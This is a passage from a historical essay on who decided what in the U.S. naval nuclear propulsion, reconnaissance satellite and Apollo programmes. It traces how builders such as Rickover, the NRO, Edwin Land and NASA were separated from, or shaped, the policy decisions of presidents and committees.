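Removing Rickover was fairly simple once a president was willing to do it. In November 1981 John Lehman, President Reagan's Navy secretary, told Rickover that he had recommended retiring him. The public explanation was "actuarial", as Rickover was about to turn 82. Rickover had never let a successor emerge, and Beach believed he had deliberately removed each candidate. Reagan let the last extension lapse on 31 January 1982, and Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submariner with experience at Naval Reactors, took over the next day. Two years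 later nearly all the senior staff were still there.

### Executive Order 12344

Reagan's order on the future of the programme took effect the day McKee started. Lehman, who helped design it, wanted to replace one man's personal rule with a position that could pass safely from one person to the next. The table follows the text published by the Reagan Library (1982).

| Sections | Provision | Effect |
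|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One director heads both units, in the Navy and the Energy Department, and must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion | Keeps the two posts together and rules out an unqualified political appointee |
| 3 | The two secretaries appoint the director, with the President's approval, for eight years; they can end or extend the term only if both agree | Neither department can dismiss the director alone |
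| 4 | A serving officer who becomes director is nominated for full admiral | Congress need not force a promotion |
| 5 and 7 | Duties run from research and design to disposal, and include training and a say in choosing personnel | Delivery authority covers the reactor's whole life |
| 5 and 8 | The director sets and enforces safety standards | The builder remains the inspector |
| 6 and 9 | The director reports through an assistant secretary at Energy and to the chief of naval operations, with direct access to both secretaries | Bad news can bypass the officials in between |

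The order assigns many duties, all concerning propulsion. It leaves the Navy to decide how many ships to request, what weapons they carry, where they go, and whether a new class should have a reactor at all. Rickover never observed a boundary nearly this clear.

However, the order does not enforce that boundary, and a director may still lobby legislators or brief the press. The order sets up no second group of experts to check the director's advice. It also does not limit extensions, so another director could serve for thirty years if successive secretaries kept agreeing. Both secretaries work for the President, who could get around the protection against dismissal by telling them to agree.

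A later president could have cancelled the order with a signature. Congress prevented this in 1984 by providing that the order's terms "shall remain in force until changed by law" (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*). In 1999 Congress put the Energy Department's half of the programme under a new body, the National Nuclear Security Administration. The director now reports to the energy secretary through that body's head, but keeps direct access to the secretary (U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*).

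In December 2025 Congress placed the 1984 provision in title 10, which covers the armed forces. The sentence in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) is the same as before, so the director's powers did not change. The arrangement has now lasted longer under statute than it did under Rickover, which suggests it did not depend entirely on him.

### A promotion in 2015 and a battleship in 2026

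The eight-year term protects a director from being forced out, but he can still choose to leave for another post. In 2015, less than three years into Admiral John Richardson's term as director, President Obama nominated him to be chief of naval operations. Lehman objected in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Obama Torpedoes the Nuclear Navy*. He thought Richardson would probably do the new job well, but he also thought the precedent could have grave consequences for the nuclear fleet. Richardson took the post that September.

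Lehman had a point about incentives as well as continuity. A director who hopes for promotion has a reason to please those who can grant it, and a long fixed term is supposed to remove that reason. But barring directors from higher office would deprive the Navy of some of its best candidates for those posts and might discourage good officers from becoming director. A narrower rule could let directors move up only after finishing their terms.

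Nuclear-powered surface warships returned to the Navy's plans in 2026, apparently not because of Naval Reactors. In January the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said that nuclear engines would delay a planned class of battleships past the date the Navy needed them. In April the Navy secretary, John Phelan, also said the ships were unlikely to be nuclear, and he lost his job two days later. But on 11 May the Navy's shipbuilding plan showed that the battleships, named after President Trump, would be nuclear-powered. Caudle told Congress that week that abandoning nuclear surface ships had been "one of the largest mistakes" the Navy ever made.

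*Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's "Largest Mistakes"* (Trevithick, 2026) attributes the decision to the Navy and names no individual. The order of events suggests pressure from above. Trump said Phelan had clashed with others, mostly over building and buying ships, and reports linked his dismissal partly to the battleships. This evidence is circumstantial, and Caudle said he changed his mind because Iranian attacks had disrupted fuel supplies for American ships in the Middle East. There is no sign that the director of Naval Reactors campaigned for the change. However, the builders' earlier work shaped the result, because the battleships will use the reactor already designed for the newest aircraft carriers.

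The first ship will cost an estimated $17 billion and will not enter service before 2036, so any later president or Congress can still cancel the class.

### The five decisions

| Decision | Under Rickover | Since 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Defense secretaries and Congress, often at Rickover's urging | The Navy, presidents and Congress |
| What it must do | The Navy formally; Rickover's reactor plants settled much of it for submarines | The Navy, within what the reactors allow |
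| How to build it | Naval Reactors, for everything to do with propulsion | Naval Reactors |
| Whether and how to use it | The Navy and the President, though Rickover could withhold approval to start a reactor | The Navy and the President, with crews subject to the director's safety rules |
| When to stop | Presidents and Congress ended the nuclear cruisers; no president ended Rickover's tenure until 1982 | The Navy, presidents and Congress |

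Rickover's authority over how to build reactors was good for the Navy, but nobody has shown that it required his influence over policy. The programme kept its safety record after 1982 under directors who were far less prominent in national politics. In 1953 Rickover did need friends in Congress to keep his job long enough to build anything, as he might have argued, but his job was no longer in such danger by 1974, when he helped to write national policy on warships.

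The second row of the table remains the weak point. Several offices in the Navy and the Pentagon could state what a submarine should do, but none had a competing design ready when one was needed. The reconnaissance satellite programme, which began in the same years, had a separate body state its requirements.

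## Reconnaissance satellites, 1954 to the present: one body builds, another says what to photograph

The United States developed reconnaissance satellites in the 1950s because it knew very little about Soviet bombers and missiles. Erickson (2005), in *Into the Unknown Together*, calls the search for reliable pictures of the Soviet Union the driving force behind President Eisenhower's space policy. A secret office bought and flew the satellites. Committees drawn from the intelligence agencies chose what to photograph, and a separate centre interpreted the film. The committees were a requirements body, meaning a group separate from the builder that states what the product must do.

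### Why Eisenhower kept the decisions close

In 1954 Edwin Land, the inventor who founded Polaroid, led a panel that reviewed American intelligence for President Eisenhower. The panel backed the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that the Air Force had turned down. *Edwin Land's Cold War Intelligence Legacy* (Heitchue, 2025) recounts how Land persuaded Eisenhower to have the CIA fly it, with Air Force help. Land argued that no statesman could risk provoking a war by sending the Air Force over Soviet territory.

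Pictures from 24 U-2 flights showed that the United States had overestimated Soviet bomber production. Eisenhower nevertheless grew uncomfortable about approving each mission. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot. American officials told lies that Moscow quickly exposed, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cancelled a summit meeting. The diplomatic damage from a failed flight fell on the President, so he had good reason to keep the decision to fly for himself.

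Eisenhower also had reason to distrust the Air Force's plans for satellites. Its project, later called SAMOS, had a budget of only $3 million in 1956 and was meant mainly for Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and wanted warning of an attack. By 1960 the command was asking for photographs of the entire Soviet Union every week, and in some cases every day. In May of that year George Kistiakowsky, the President's science adviser, told him that meeting every proposed requirement would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a year, which Kistiakowsky called "simply absurd". *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits* (Richelson, 2003) reports that he thought the problem was that nobody was controlling what the military asked for.

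Eisenhower responded with a memorandum on 10 June that asked about policy authority and delivery authority separately, as few overseers in the earlier cases had done. On policy, he asked what intelligence the satellites were supposed to supply, whether those needs were sound, and who supervised them. On delivery, he asked whether the planned satellites could meet the needs.

The reviewers reported to Eisenhower on 25 August. They said the most urgent need was information about Soviet missile sites, and that SAMOS could not supply it soon by scanning film in orbit and radioing the pictures down. They recommended returning the film itself to Earth and having the general in charge of SAMOS answer directly to the Secretary of the Air Force, a civilian. Eisenhower agreed. Within three weeks the Secretary had told the Air Force's chief of staff that there would be no review or approval by anyone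 between the general and the Secretary.

The uniformed Air Staff had spent much of the summer fighting proposals of this kind. Air Force officers still ran the project, so the change was smaller than the one Congress made in 1958, when it put civil spaceflight under NASA, a civilian agency. But the generals who wanted the pictures for their own war plans were no longer in the chain of command.

### CORONA

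Meanwhile a second satellite was close to working. In February 1958 Eisenhower had approved CORONA, a stopgap that would drop its exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. The CIA supplied the camera, awarded the contracts and kept the project secret, while the Air Force provided the rockets and handled launch and recovery. Richard Bissell of the CIA managed the project, as he had the U-2, with an Air Force general as his deputy. The public knew the launches as a scientific programme called Discoverer.

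By 1 May 1960 there had been eleven launches, and Richelson notes that all had failed, for various reasons. That record is weak evidence for an overseer deciding whether to stop. Even if each launch had a one-in-five chance of success, eleven straight failures would happen about 9 per cent of the time (0.8^11). Eisenhower had to rely on the engineers' explanations of what had gone wrong and whether they had fixed it, and he let them continue.

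CORONA's fourteenth mission, launched on 18 August 1960, returned the first film. A week later Land unrolled a spool of it across the floor of the Oval Office. CORONA's pictures soon showed that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, a major issue in American politics, did not exist. SAMOS never delivered what its planners had promised, and CORONA, meant as a stopgap, flew for more than a decade.

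### The National Reconnaissance Office and its customers

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) has two founding dates. On 31 August 1960 the Air Force Secretary created the office that ran SAMOS, and on 6 September 1961 the CIA and the Defense Department agreed to manage all spy satellites and spy planes as one national programme. The government classified even the NRO's existence. Its main parts belonged to other organisations. From 1962 the Air Force's satellite office was Program A, the CIA's was Program B and the Navy's was Program C.

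The NRO was supposed to respond only to the United States Intelligence Board, which was made up of the intelligence agencies and chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, who also headed the CIA. The Board's Committee on Overhead Reconnaissance chose targets, and the National Photographic Interpretation Center studied the film. A small group of the National Security Council supervised sensitive operations, and a U-2 flight over hostile territory needed approval from above the NRO. The President also controlled secrecy. The day after he saw the first CORONA film, Eisenhower signed an order restricting discussion of satellite pictures to people on an approved list.

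As early as 1962, the National Security Agency (NSA), an NRO customer that intercepts foreign communications, argued that it should develop the satellite equipment for collecting signals. The CIA and Air Force officials who ran the NRO's programmes disagreed. They proposed that the NSA help interpret the requirements and receive the signals, while the NRO made the decisions and built and operated the equipment.

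The separation was real for the Air Force but only partial for the CIA, which was involved in every stage. The CIA's director chaired the Board that set requirements, its engineers built cameras, and the interpretation centre belonged to it.

### One airfield on a list

In 1968 the Committee on Imagery Requirements and Exploitation, or COMIREX, was doing the target committee's work. One of its targets was an airfield at Nan Ning in southern China, near North Vietnam. Requests for pictures went first to a subcommittee on collection requirements, whose members ranked them against other requests. When a member asked in October 1968 whether some requirements would interfere with others, the chairman talked about giving them a different priority, according to the minutes of COMIREX (1968).

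The full committee compared its needs with what the satellites could do. The index to COMIREX's *Committee on Imagery Requirements and Exploitation* (1969) lists a briefing on satellite operations, a discussion of CORONA scheduling and a report on interpretation, all at one January meeting. A July agenda from COMIREX (1971) lists the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency representatives as members and the NRO representative as a consultant, so the NRO, as the builder, could explain what was possible without being one of the customers.

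NRO staff then turned the list into instructions for the camera, since a satellite passing over southern China could not photograph everything there. After the capsule came down, interpreters examined the film. The subcommittee's staff also tallied the usable coverage of each priority target in the region, so members could see which requests the satellites had met.

On 7 October 1968 the CIA recommended dropping Nan Ning from the priority list, and the subcommittee agreed the next day. No builder gained or lost anything from the decision, which is the main advantage of having one body build the satellites and another choose the targets. An organisation that both flew the satellite and chose its targets would have had a reason to prefer whatever its camera photographed best.

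Technical and policy authority were harder to separate over launch dates. In February 1965 an officer on the NRO's staff told a CIA representative that the office had scheduled 16 CORONA launches for that year and would keep to the schedule. The CIA representative replied that missions should fly when intelligence required them. Delivery authority normally includes scheduling, but this schedule also determined when the country would have new pictures. This account comes from the CIA's memorandum, and the agency had no reason to mention the practical advantages of a steady launch rate.

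### Four agreements in four years

The CIA and the Air Force could not agree on who should build what. In *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program 1960-1965*, the NRO's official history, Perry's chapter on the last two of those years is titled "Years of Acrimony". The two sides signed four main agreements.

| Agreement | Who ran the NRO | Position of the CIA |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | A CIA official and the Air Force under secretary, jointly | Equal partner |
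| May 1962 | One director, under the defense secretary and the CIA's director | Kept the secret projects it already managed |
| March 1963 | One director, under the defense secretary | Supplied a deputy, and lost its guaranteed control of those projects |
| August 1965 | One director, under the defense secretary and guided by an executive committee | Its director had a vote on the committee, and it built the cameras assigned to it |

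The first agreement relied on the friendship between Joseph Charyk, the Air Force under secretary, and Bissell. They worked well together, but Charyk warned in July 1961 that joint leadership would depend on "mutual understanding and trust". Bissell left in February 1962 after the failed CIA invasion of Cuba. By late October, Charyk and Bissell's successor at the CIA, Herbert Scoville, were no longer speaking.

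Brockway McMillan, who succeeded Charyk in 1963, read the new agreement as giving him full command and tried to move technical control of CORONA to the Air Force. Albert Wheelon, a 34-year-old physicist who took over from Scoville that summer, resisted. In December the CIA's director, John McCone, warned McMillan that he would liquidate the NRO rather than let the Air Force bureaucracy absorb CORONA.

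Personal hostility made the dispute worse, but Richelson argues that the two institutions would have clashed anyway. CIA officials believed that the Air Force, having failed with SAMOS, wanted to take over the CIA's success. Charyk and his staff considered the NRO a national office that happened to use Air Force people. The CIA was understandably sceptical, since the NRO's director was an Air Force official and most of his staff were Air Force officers.

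The President's advisers disagreed about the remedy. In May 1964 his intelligence advisory board recommended that the Air Force manage, buy and operate all reconnaissance satellites. Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, objected that this would give the Air Force nearly complete control, with serious consequences if a future defense secretary were weaker. He wanted both the Air Force and the CIA to remain capable of developing satellites.

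The agreement of August 1965 came closer to Keeny's view. It created an Executive Committee with three voting members: the deputy defense secretary, the Director of Central Intelligence and the President's science adviser. The committee approved the budget and decided which organisation would develop each new system. The NRO's director attended without a vote. The CIA or the Air Force could develop a camera, depending on which was better equipped, while the Air Force built the spacecraft and rockets. The Director of Central Intelligence decided which targets had priority and how often to photograph them. If the committee could not agree, the defense secretary decided.

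The deputy defense secretary had already dismissed McMillan, whose job lacked the fixed term later given to the head of Naval Reactors. McMillan called the agreement "a victory for the wrong guy", while Wheelon thought it provided "adult supervision". The agreement gave the largest decisions to officials senior enough to answer for them. However, two of the three voters were responsible for organisations that built satellites, so only the science adviser had no such organisation to defend.

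### What the rivalry bought

When McCone offered Wheelon the job in 1963, Wheelon suggested that the CIA could compete with the Air Force as Livermore had competed with Los Alamos. The search for CORONA's successor is the best test of that idea.

A panel under the physicist Edward Purcell had concluded in 1963 that the country did not need a new wide-area satellite with a resolution of four to six feet. Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest thing a picture can show. The CIA's chief interpreter had told the panel that five-foot pictures yielded no more intelligence than ten-foot ones. Wheelon then recruited a group under the physicist Sidney Drell, which blurred aerial photographs to five levels and tested what interpreters could find in them. The tests showed that wide-area pictures with two-foot resolution would greatly improve interpreters' ability to spot new installations.

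The two findings are compatible, because a small improvement may be useless even if a larger one is useful. Drell's test was also a sensible way to set a requirement, since it measured what users could do with the product before anyone designed it. But Wheelon, who commissioned the test, wanted to build the satellite that its results supported.

He began work on a design called FULCRUM with CIA money, and McMillan found out only in June 1964. McMillan backed a rival design, the S-2. That July the Intelligence Board called for a new satellite without specifying its characteristics. The CIA's engineers decided some of these themselves, insisting that the camera scan 60 degrees to each side of the satellite's path. On flat ground that covers a strip three times as wide as scanning 30 degrees (tan 60° ÷ tan 30° = 3), but the camera looks through much more air at the edges, which blurs the picture.

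The requirements body had left the width of the camera's scan open, and a builder's choice became the specification. Itek, the company designing the camera, thought the requirement unreasonable and withdrew in February 1965, telling McMillan and Land that it could not survive under "the domination of the CIA". Perkin-Elmer eventually won the contract, probably because the NRO's next director gave a wide scan high priority in judging the designs. In service the satellite, by then called HEXAGON, normally scanned only 30 degrees to each side.

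Still, having two builders gave President Nixon a choice. On 9 April 1969 he ordered HEXAGON cancelled to save money, but kept the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, an Air Force space station that would have carried astronauts and a powerful camera. Richard Helms, by then head of the CIA, argued that HEXAGON would be much better for checking whether the Soviet Union was keeping to an arms agreement. Nixon reversed his decision on 21 April and cancelled the laboratory in June.

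The builders also had different strengths. General Lew Allen, who held several senior NRO posts, thought the Air Force's engineers were better at finishing on time and within budget, and the CIA's at coming up with new ideas. A single builder would probably have lacked one of those strengths.

But much of the quarrelling produced no alternative for anyone to choose. For years the two sides fought over who could instruct the contractors on CORONA, a single satellite program, and who could see data from its camera. Spending was also hard to track. The CIA started RHYOLITE, a satellite for intercepting signals from Soviet missile tests, with its own funds, and an NRO staff member recalled that the office's comptroller never found out what it cost. Wheelon himself argued against all-out competition in 1965 because too few companies could do the work.

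Competition over designs was therefore worth paying for, at least sometimes, but competition for control of a single satellite was mostly waste. The 1965 committee reduced the competition for control without ending the competition over designs.

### Land's appeal to Nixon

Film from all these satellites often reached analysts after a crisis was over. By 1969 the NRO had two main proposals for fixing this. The CIA wanted an electronic satellite, later named KENNEN. It would use an array of light sensors to turn the image into a signal, then send the signal to the ground through a relay satellite. The Air Force offered FROG, short for Film Read Out GAMBIT, which would develop film aboard an existing type of satellite, scan it with a laser and transmit the result.

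Officials first had to decide how quickly the country needed its pictures, and they never agreed. The Space Review describes a long disagreement over whether the pictures had to arrive within an hour or within a few days. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, was content to wait one to three days. Eugene Fubini, a former Pentagon research official, objected to the plan to deliver pictures to Washington within an hour of the satellite's pass. He also pointed out that officials struggled to name 50,000 valid targets, while the NRO planned to try for 160,000 by 1972. Helms, who wanted the electronic satellite, admitted that there were already too few people to interpret HEXAGON's film.

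In *Intersections in real time*, Day describes the argument in the Executive Committee. John McLucas, the NRO's director, reported an estimate that FROG would cost about a third as much to develop as the electronic satellite, and warned that HEXAGON had cost more than twice its first estimate. In January 1971 the committee kept funding both projects. McLucas calculated that together they would take about a third of the NRO's budget for the foreseeable future and increase the total by 20 per cent. Most of the senior officials he consulted wanted to delay the electronic satellite, but Helms did not.

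Land had been recommending the electronic design since 1969, as chairman of the panel that advised the White House on reconnaissance technology. He admired its "breathtaking simplicity" because it had few moving parts. Other experts noted that it needed a very large mirror, an untried relay satellite and components that nobody could yet make.

In April 1971 the budget director told the committee that Nixon wanted pictures in nearly real time, and wanted them early. This favoured FROG, which needed about three years. The Space Review's *FROG* dates the project's approval to around this time.

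On 4 June Land met President Nixon as a member of the intelligence advisory board. According to the record that Heitchue reprints, Land said that every major step in overhead reconnaissance had needed direct presidential backing, because no bureaucracy could take such risks alone. He called FROG the cautious choice and the electronic satellite a "quantum technological advance". He asked Nixon to intervene personally, saying that the President could cut the electronic satellite's development from five years to three just by saying it should be done.

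By July the Executive Committee still could not agree, so Helms and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Nixon separately. Both supported the electronic satellite, though Laird doubted that it would be ready early. Nixon had wanted pictures early, but he chose the electronic satellite, which took longer to develop, and stopped FROG. He set a target of 1976. The first KENNEN entered service that year, about five years after the decision, rather than the three Land had promised.

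Land held no government post and had no authority over delivery, so he was not strictly a builder. But he had a seat on a policy body and direct access to the President, two of the routes to influence that builders use. He also chaired the technical panel whose assessment the overseers relied on, so they could not easily separate his expertise from his enthusiasm.

Someone on the FROG side said, in an account the NRO has since released, that the need was "never really there" and that a "technological imperative" drove the choice. The same person admitted thinking, cynically, that the work on FROG was partly a way to show that the government did not have to build its rival. That was the losing side's view, but it points to a useful function of a second design, which is that it lets the government turn down the first.

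The Intelligence Board had called a fast system urgently needed, so Land did not invent the requirement. Helms later called the satellite an absolute breakthrough, while Allen still thought the country could have done without it. Nixon heard from both the CIA and the Pentagon and could have refused. The decision was properly his, but Land influenced it heavily. Separating requirements from building gave little protection because the people responsible for requirements had not settled what they wanted.

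### The arrangement today

Congress wrote the division of labour into law in the 1990s. Amendments to the National Security Act made the NRO responsible for developing, buying and operating reconnaissance satellites, and made what is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency responsible for directing what they photograph and coordinating the interpretation of the images. That agency has its own staff and budget, whereas COMIREX, which had earlier done part of the job, was a committee of representatives from many agencies.

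The NRO's tie to the Air Force loosened in 2005, when the government stopped appointing one person as both NRO director and Air Force under secretary. According to *The Split-Up in Space* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, two members of Congress warned that the office would lose a senior advocate and, as a result, good Air Force staff. CIA officials in the 1960s, by contrast, had wanted a full-time director to make the office less dependent on the Air Force.

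The larger recent change is that the government no longer needs to own every satellite it uses. The NRO took over buying commercial satellite pictures in 2017. Pete Muend, an official in charge of that work, said in an article republished by SD Québec that the aim was to "buy everywhere we can and only build what we have to". According to The Journal of Space Commerce, an NRO purchase in February 2026 and a contract for Satellogic in May show that buyers now require frequent pictures at guaranteed intervals. In these contracts the government states how often it needs a picture and leaves the satellite's design to the company. This separates the two roles more cleanly than the CIA and the Air Force ever did, but it works only for pictures that a company can also sell to other customers.

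### The five decisions

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to build | Eisenhower for CORONA and Nixon for KENNEN; the Executive Committee for most systems after 1965 |
| What it must do | The Intelligence Board in general terms; the builders filled in much of the camera's performance |
| How to build it | The CIA and the Air Force, which fought over their shares until 1965 |
| Whether and how to use it | Presidents and their advisers for dangerous flights and secrecy; committees for targets; the NRO for much of the launch schedule |
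| When to stop | Nixon ended the Manned Orbiting Laboratory and FROG |

The separation worked best for choosing targets. Committee members chose them repeatedly, with a working satellite, and could check the film to see whether they had asked for the right things. This is the clearest success so far in keeping builders out of a policy decision, and it did not depend on the builders' restraint.

The committees had much less success with satellites that did not yet exist. They could ask for faster or sharper pictures, but had little basis for saying how much faster or sharper, or what the improvement was worth. Drell's experiment provided some evidence on these questions for HEXAGON. Nobody found a comparable test for KENNEN, and the President had to choose between the design a trusted inventor recommended and a cheaper one.

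## Apollo, 1958 to 1972: a political goal and an agency head between the President and the engineers

Project Apollo, which landed twelve Americans on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, had no users like those of a reconnaissance satellite, who could study its film and ask for something different next time. President Kennedy chose a Moon landing in May 1961 to show the world that the United States could beat the Soviet Union at something very difficult. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), then less than three years old, had picked the same goal in 1959 for technical reasons. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, worked between the President and the engineers and at times resisted both.

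### NASA's goal before it was Kennedy's

In April 1959 NASA formed a committee to decide what should follow Project Mercury, which was to put one person at a time into orbit. Under the law that created it, NASA was to develop vehicles that could carry living things through space, but nobody in the government had decided where those vehicles should go. The committee considered an orbiting laboratory but chose a lunar landing. George Low, a NASA headquarters official, pressed hardest for the landing. Members thought it was worthwhile in itself and would direct research towards travel beyond Earth orbit. Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, part of his history of the decision, describes them as working largely in "a political vacuum".

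The armed forces had lunar plans too. In 1958 the Air Force proposed a landing by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. The Army wanted a twelve-man outpost by late 1966, requiring 149 launches of the large Saturn rocket. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, later admitted that "we had no military arguments" for going to the Moon. He and his colleagues wanted a goal that would justify a large space effort, and the Army wanted work for the German rocket engineers it employed under Wernher von Braun.

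None of this produced a lunar programme, because President Eisenhower did not want one. In late 1960 he also refused NASA the money to develop a spacecraft to follow Mercury. NASA's staff kept planning anyway. In October 1960 the agency paid three companies to study designs, and Low set up a group to plan a landing, partly to provide "a proper justification for Apollo". In February 1961 Low's group reported that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough and could happen within the decade for about $7 billion. Seamans (2005), NASA's general manager at the time, admits in his memoir *Project Apollo* that this estimate left out a great deal, including all the flights of Gemini, the two-man spacecraft in which astronauts later practised for Apollo.

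Kennedy hesitated as well. In March 1961 he added $126 million to NASA's budget, mostly for larger rockets, but none of the $42.6 million the agency wanted for the Apollo spacecraft. Most of those involved expected him to return to the question in the autumn.

### From Kennedy's questions to Webb's memorandum

On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Two days later Robert Seamans told a House committee that NASA aimed to land on the Moon in 1969 or 1970. Congressman David King said that the Soviets were aiming for 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of their revolution, and asked whether the United States could match that. Seamans replied that "the goal may very well be achievable". One of Kennedy's aides complained to Webb, and Seamans later conceded that his testimony at times "bordered on insubordination".

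Another congressman, Edgar Chenoweth, asked Seamans whether a landing was important enough to justify neglecting other programmes. Seamans said he could not answer that, and Chenoweth remarked that the decision belonged at a higher level. Seamans thought that the people should make it, through Congress and the President. Chenoweth objected that the people lacked Seamans's technical knowledge and could not be expected to make it. A colleague then asked whether the decision wasn't the responsibility of the committee's members, as the people's representatives.

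On 20 April Kennedy wrote to Vice President Lyndon Johnson to ask whether the country could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket that landed there, or a flight that took a man there and back. He asked whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also wanted to know what it would cost and whether people were working 24 hours a day.

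Kennedy had already made a policy decision by asking these questions, because they required a project to be both dramatic and winnable. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled that Kennedy would have preferred a spectacular achievement on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, if it could have impressed people as much.

But only engineers could say which projects were winnable. NASA told Johnson that the Soviets would certainly be first with a laboratory for several people, but that the United States might land a man on the Moon first, perhaps in 1967. Von Braun, who had by then moved to NASA with his team, gave the clearest reason. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so both countries would have to build a new one, and the Soviet lead would matter much less. However, NASA estimated that landing in 1967 instead of 1970 would raise the cost of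 its ten-year programme from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion.

Johnson also consulted Schriever and an admiral, along with three businessmen who were his friends. Wiesner considered the question political, so he did not bring in the President's Science Advisory Committee. But he warned Kennedy that its members would never accept such spending on scientific grounds.

The builders seemed to be selling a project they had wanted for years, but Webb, the head of their agency, was more cautious than Johnson. The programme taking shape went far beyond anything NASA had asked for in March, and Webb wanted his staff to finish a detailed study first. By 3 May, according to Logsdon, Johnson was "close to demanding" that NASA propose something definite. As an overseer, he was pressing Webb to promise more than Webb was ready to promise.

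On 5 May Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. The next day Webb and Seamans met Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at the Pentagon. McNamara wondered whether a Moon landing was ambitious enough and suggested Mars, which horrified Seamans. They settled on the Moon. Seamans, a Pentagon official and a Budget Bureau official spent the weekend drafting a memorandum, and Webb edited it late Sunday night.

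Webb and McNamara signed the memorandum on 8 May. They acknowledged that the scientific, commercial or military value of feats in space might be "marginal" by ordinary standards, and rested their case on prestige. "It is man, not merely machines, in space that captures the imagination," they wrote. Johnson passed the memorandum on unchanged, and on 10 May Kennedy approved the programme exactly as they had set it out.

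### The choice of deadline

The memorandum proposed a landing before the end of the decade, but NASA had based its budget plans on a landing in 1967. A draft of Kennedy's speech to Congress also gave that year. When Webb saw it, he telephoned the speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, and asked for a less exact date. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out".

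Webb's telephone call probably saved the programme from public failure. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the revised deadline but more than eighteen months after the one first proposed. NASA had enough influence to get the deadline extended before the President announced it. On the HS2 railway, by contrast, political pressure for speed pushed construction ahead of the design.

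NASA later also used the deadline to defend Apollo's budget, which at its peak was 32 per cent of all federal spending on research and development. Seamans recalls Webb telling congressional committees that even a small cut would end the chance of a landing within the decade, and few legislators could prove him wrong.

NASA therefore supplied the goal, the evidence that it was feasible, much of the memorandum and the wording of the deadline. But Eisenhower had turned down very similar plans, and Kennedy had declined to pay for the spacecraft as recently as March. The plan had changed little by May, while Gagarin's flight and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba, both in April, had changed the political situation. NASA's plan became policy when Kennedy asked a question that it answered.

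Kennedy asked Congress to consider the matter carefully. The Senate approved the money by voice vote after little debate, and the House by 354 to 59.

### Four levels of authority

| Level | Who | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The President, advised by the Budget Bureau | The goal, the deadline and the money to request |
| Top of NASA | Webb; his deputy, Hugh Dryden; and Seamans | How to divide the money, which firms to hire, and what to tell Congress |
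| Office of Manned Space Flight | Brainerd Holmes until 1963, then George Mueller | Apollo's design, tests and schedule |
| Field centres | Von Braun in Alabama for rockets, Robert Gilruth in Houston for spacecraft, Kurt Debus in Florida for launches | Detailed engineering and supervision of contractors |

Webb was a lawyer who had been President Truman's budget director. He once told Kennedy that Truman had wanted only facts from him in that job and had made the political judgements himself, but that an agency head could "talk a little bit of the political factor". As an appointee who answered for NASA's purpose, Webb was a political overseer, but he was also a builder because his agency held delivery authority.

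From November 1961 the field centres and the headquarters programme offices all reported to Seamans, who signed a document for each project that fixed its objectives, cost and schedule. Webb and Seamans had thought of putting von Braun in charge of the whole lunar programme, but Dryden said he would retire if they did. They instead hired Holmes, an engineer who had managed a network of missile-warning radars for the electronics company RCA.

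### Lunar orbit rendezvous

NASA's engineers disagreed for more than a year about how to reach the Moon. Under one plan, a single enormous rocket would carry a spacecraft straight to the surface and back. Under a second, several smaller rockets would launch parts and fuel for astronauts to put together in Earth orbit. Under a third, lunar orbit rendezvous, one rocket would send a spacecraft into orbit around the Moon, and a small lander would take two of the crew down to the surface. The two would then fly back up to the main craft and abandon the lander.

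The third plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, saved weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stayed in lunar orbit while the lander went down to the surface. A NASA committee estimated in June 1961 that this might halve the weight that had to leave Earth orbit. It would take only one launch of the larger Saturn rocket then under study, compared with two or three for assembly in Earth orbit. The committee still preferred assembly in Earth orbit, because nobody could rescue the men in the lander if the two craft failed to meet near the Moon.

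John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, thought this was a mistake. He wrote directly to Seamans in May and November 1961, bypassing several managers, and admitted that Seamans might think he was "dealing with a crank". Seamans's first impulse was to ask Houbolt's director to stop Houbolt from bothering him. But he saw merit in the idea and, thinking he could not impose it by decree, passed it to Holmes's office to examine. NASA had adopted it by the summer of 1962. Although Houbolt had bypassed the normal channels, he was arguing about an engineering question within the agency.

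Wiesner and his staff opposed the choice because they thought the manoeuvre near the Moon was too risky and that NASA had dismissed the alternatives too quickly. Relations between Wiesner and NASA became so strained that Kennedy learned of the quarrel while touring the agency's sites that September. Webb did not give way, and in November NASA confirmed the choice it had announced in July.

Wiesner had direct access to the President and his own technical staff, so Kennedy did not have to rely on NASA alone for advice. Kennedy could have overruled Webb but did not, a good example of an overseer leaving a delivery decision to the people who would have to make it work. Lunar orbit rendezvous worked on all six landings. The choice also affected policy, because assembling spacecraft in Earth orbit would have given NASA experience it could have used to build a space station, whereas a small lunar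 lander had little use beyond landing on the Moon.

### Holmes goes around Webb

Holmes quickly became well known. In August 1962 *Time* put him on its cover, and reporters called him the "Apollo czar", which annoyed Webb. By then the contractors' estimates were rising, and Holmes believed Apollo would fall behind schedule unless it got more than $400 million on top of that year's budget. He asked Webb to seek the money from Congress, and Webb refused. Webb also refused when Holmes asked to take it from NASA's other work, including space science.

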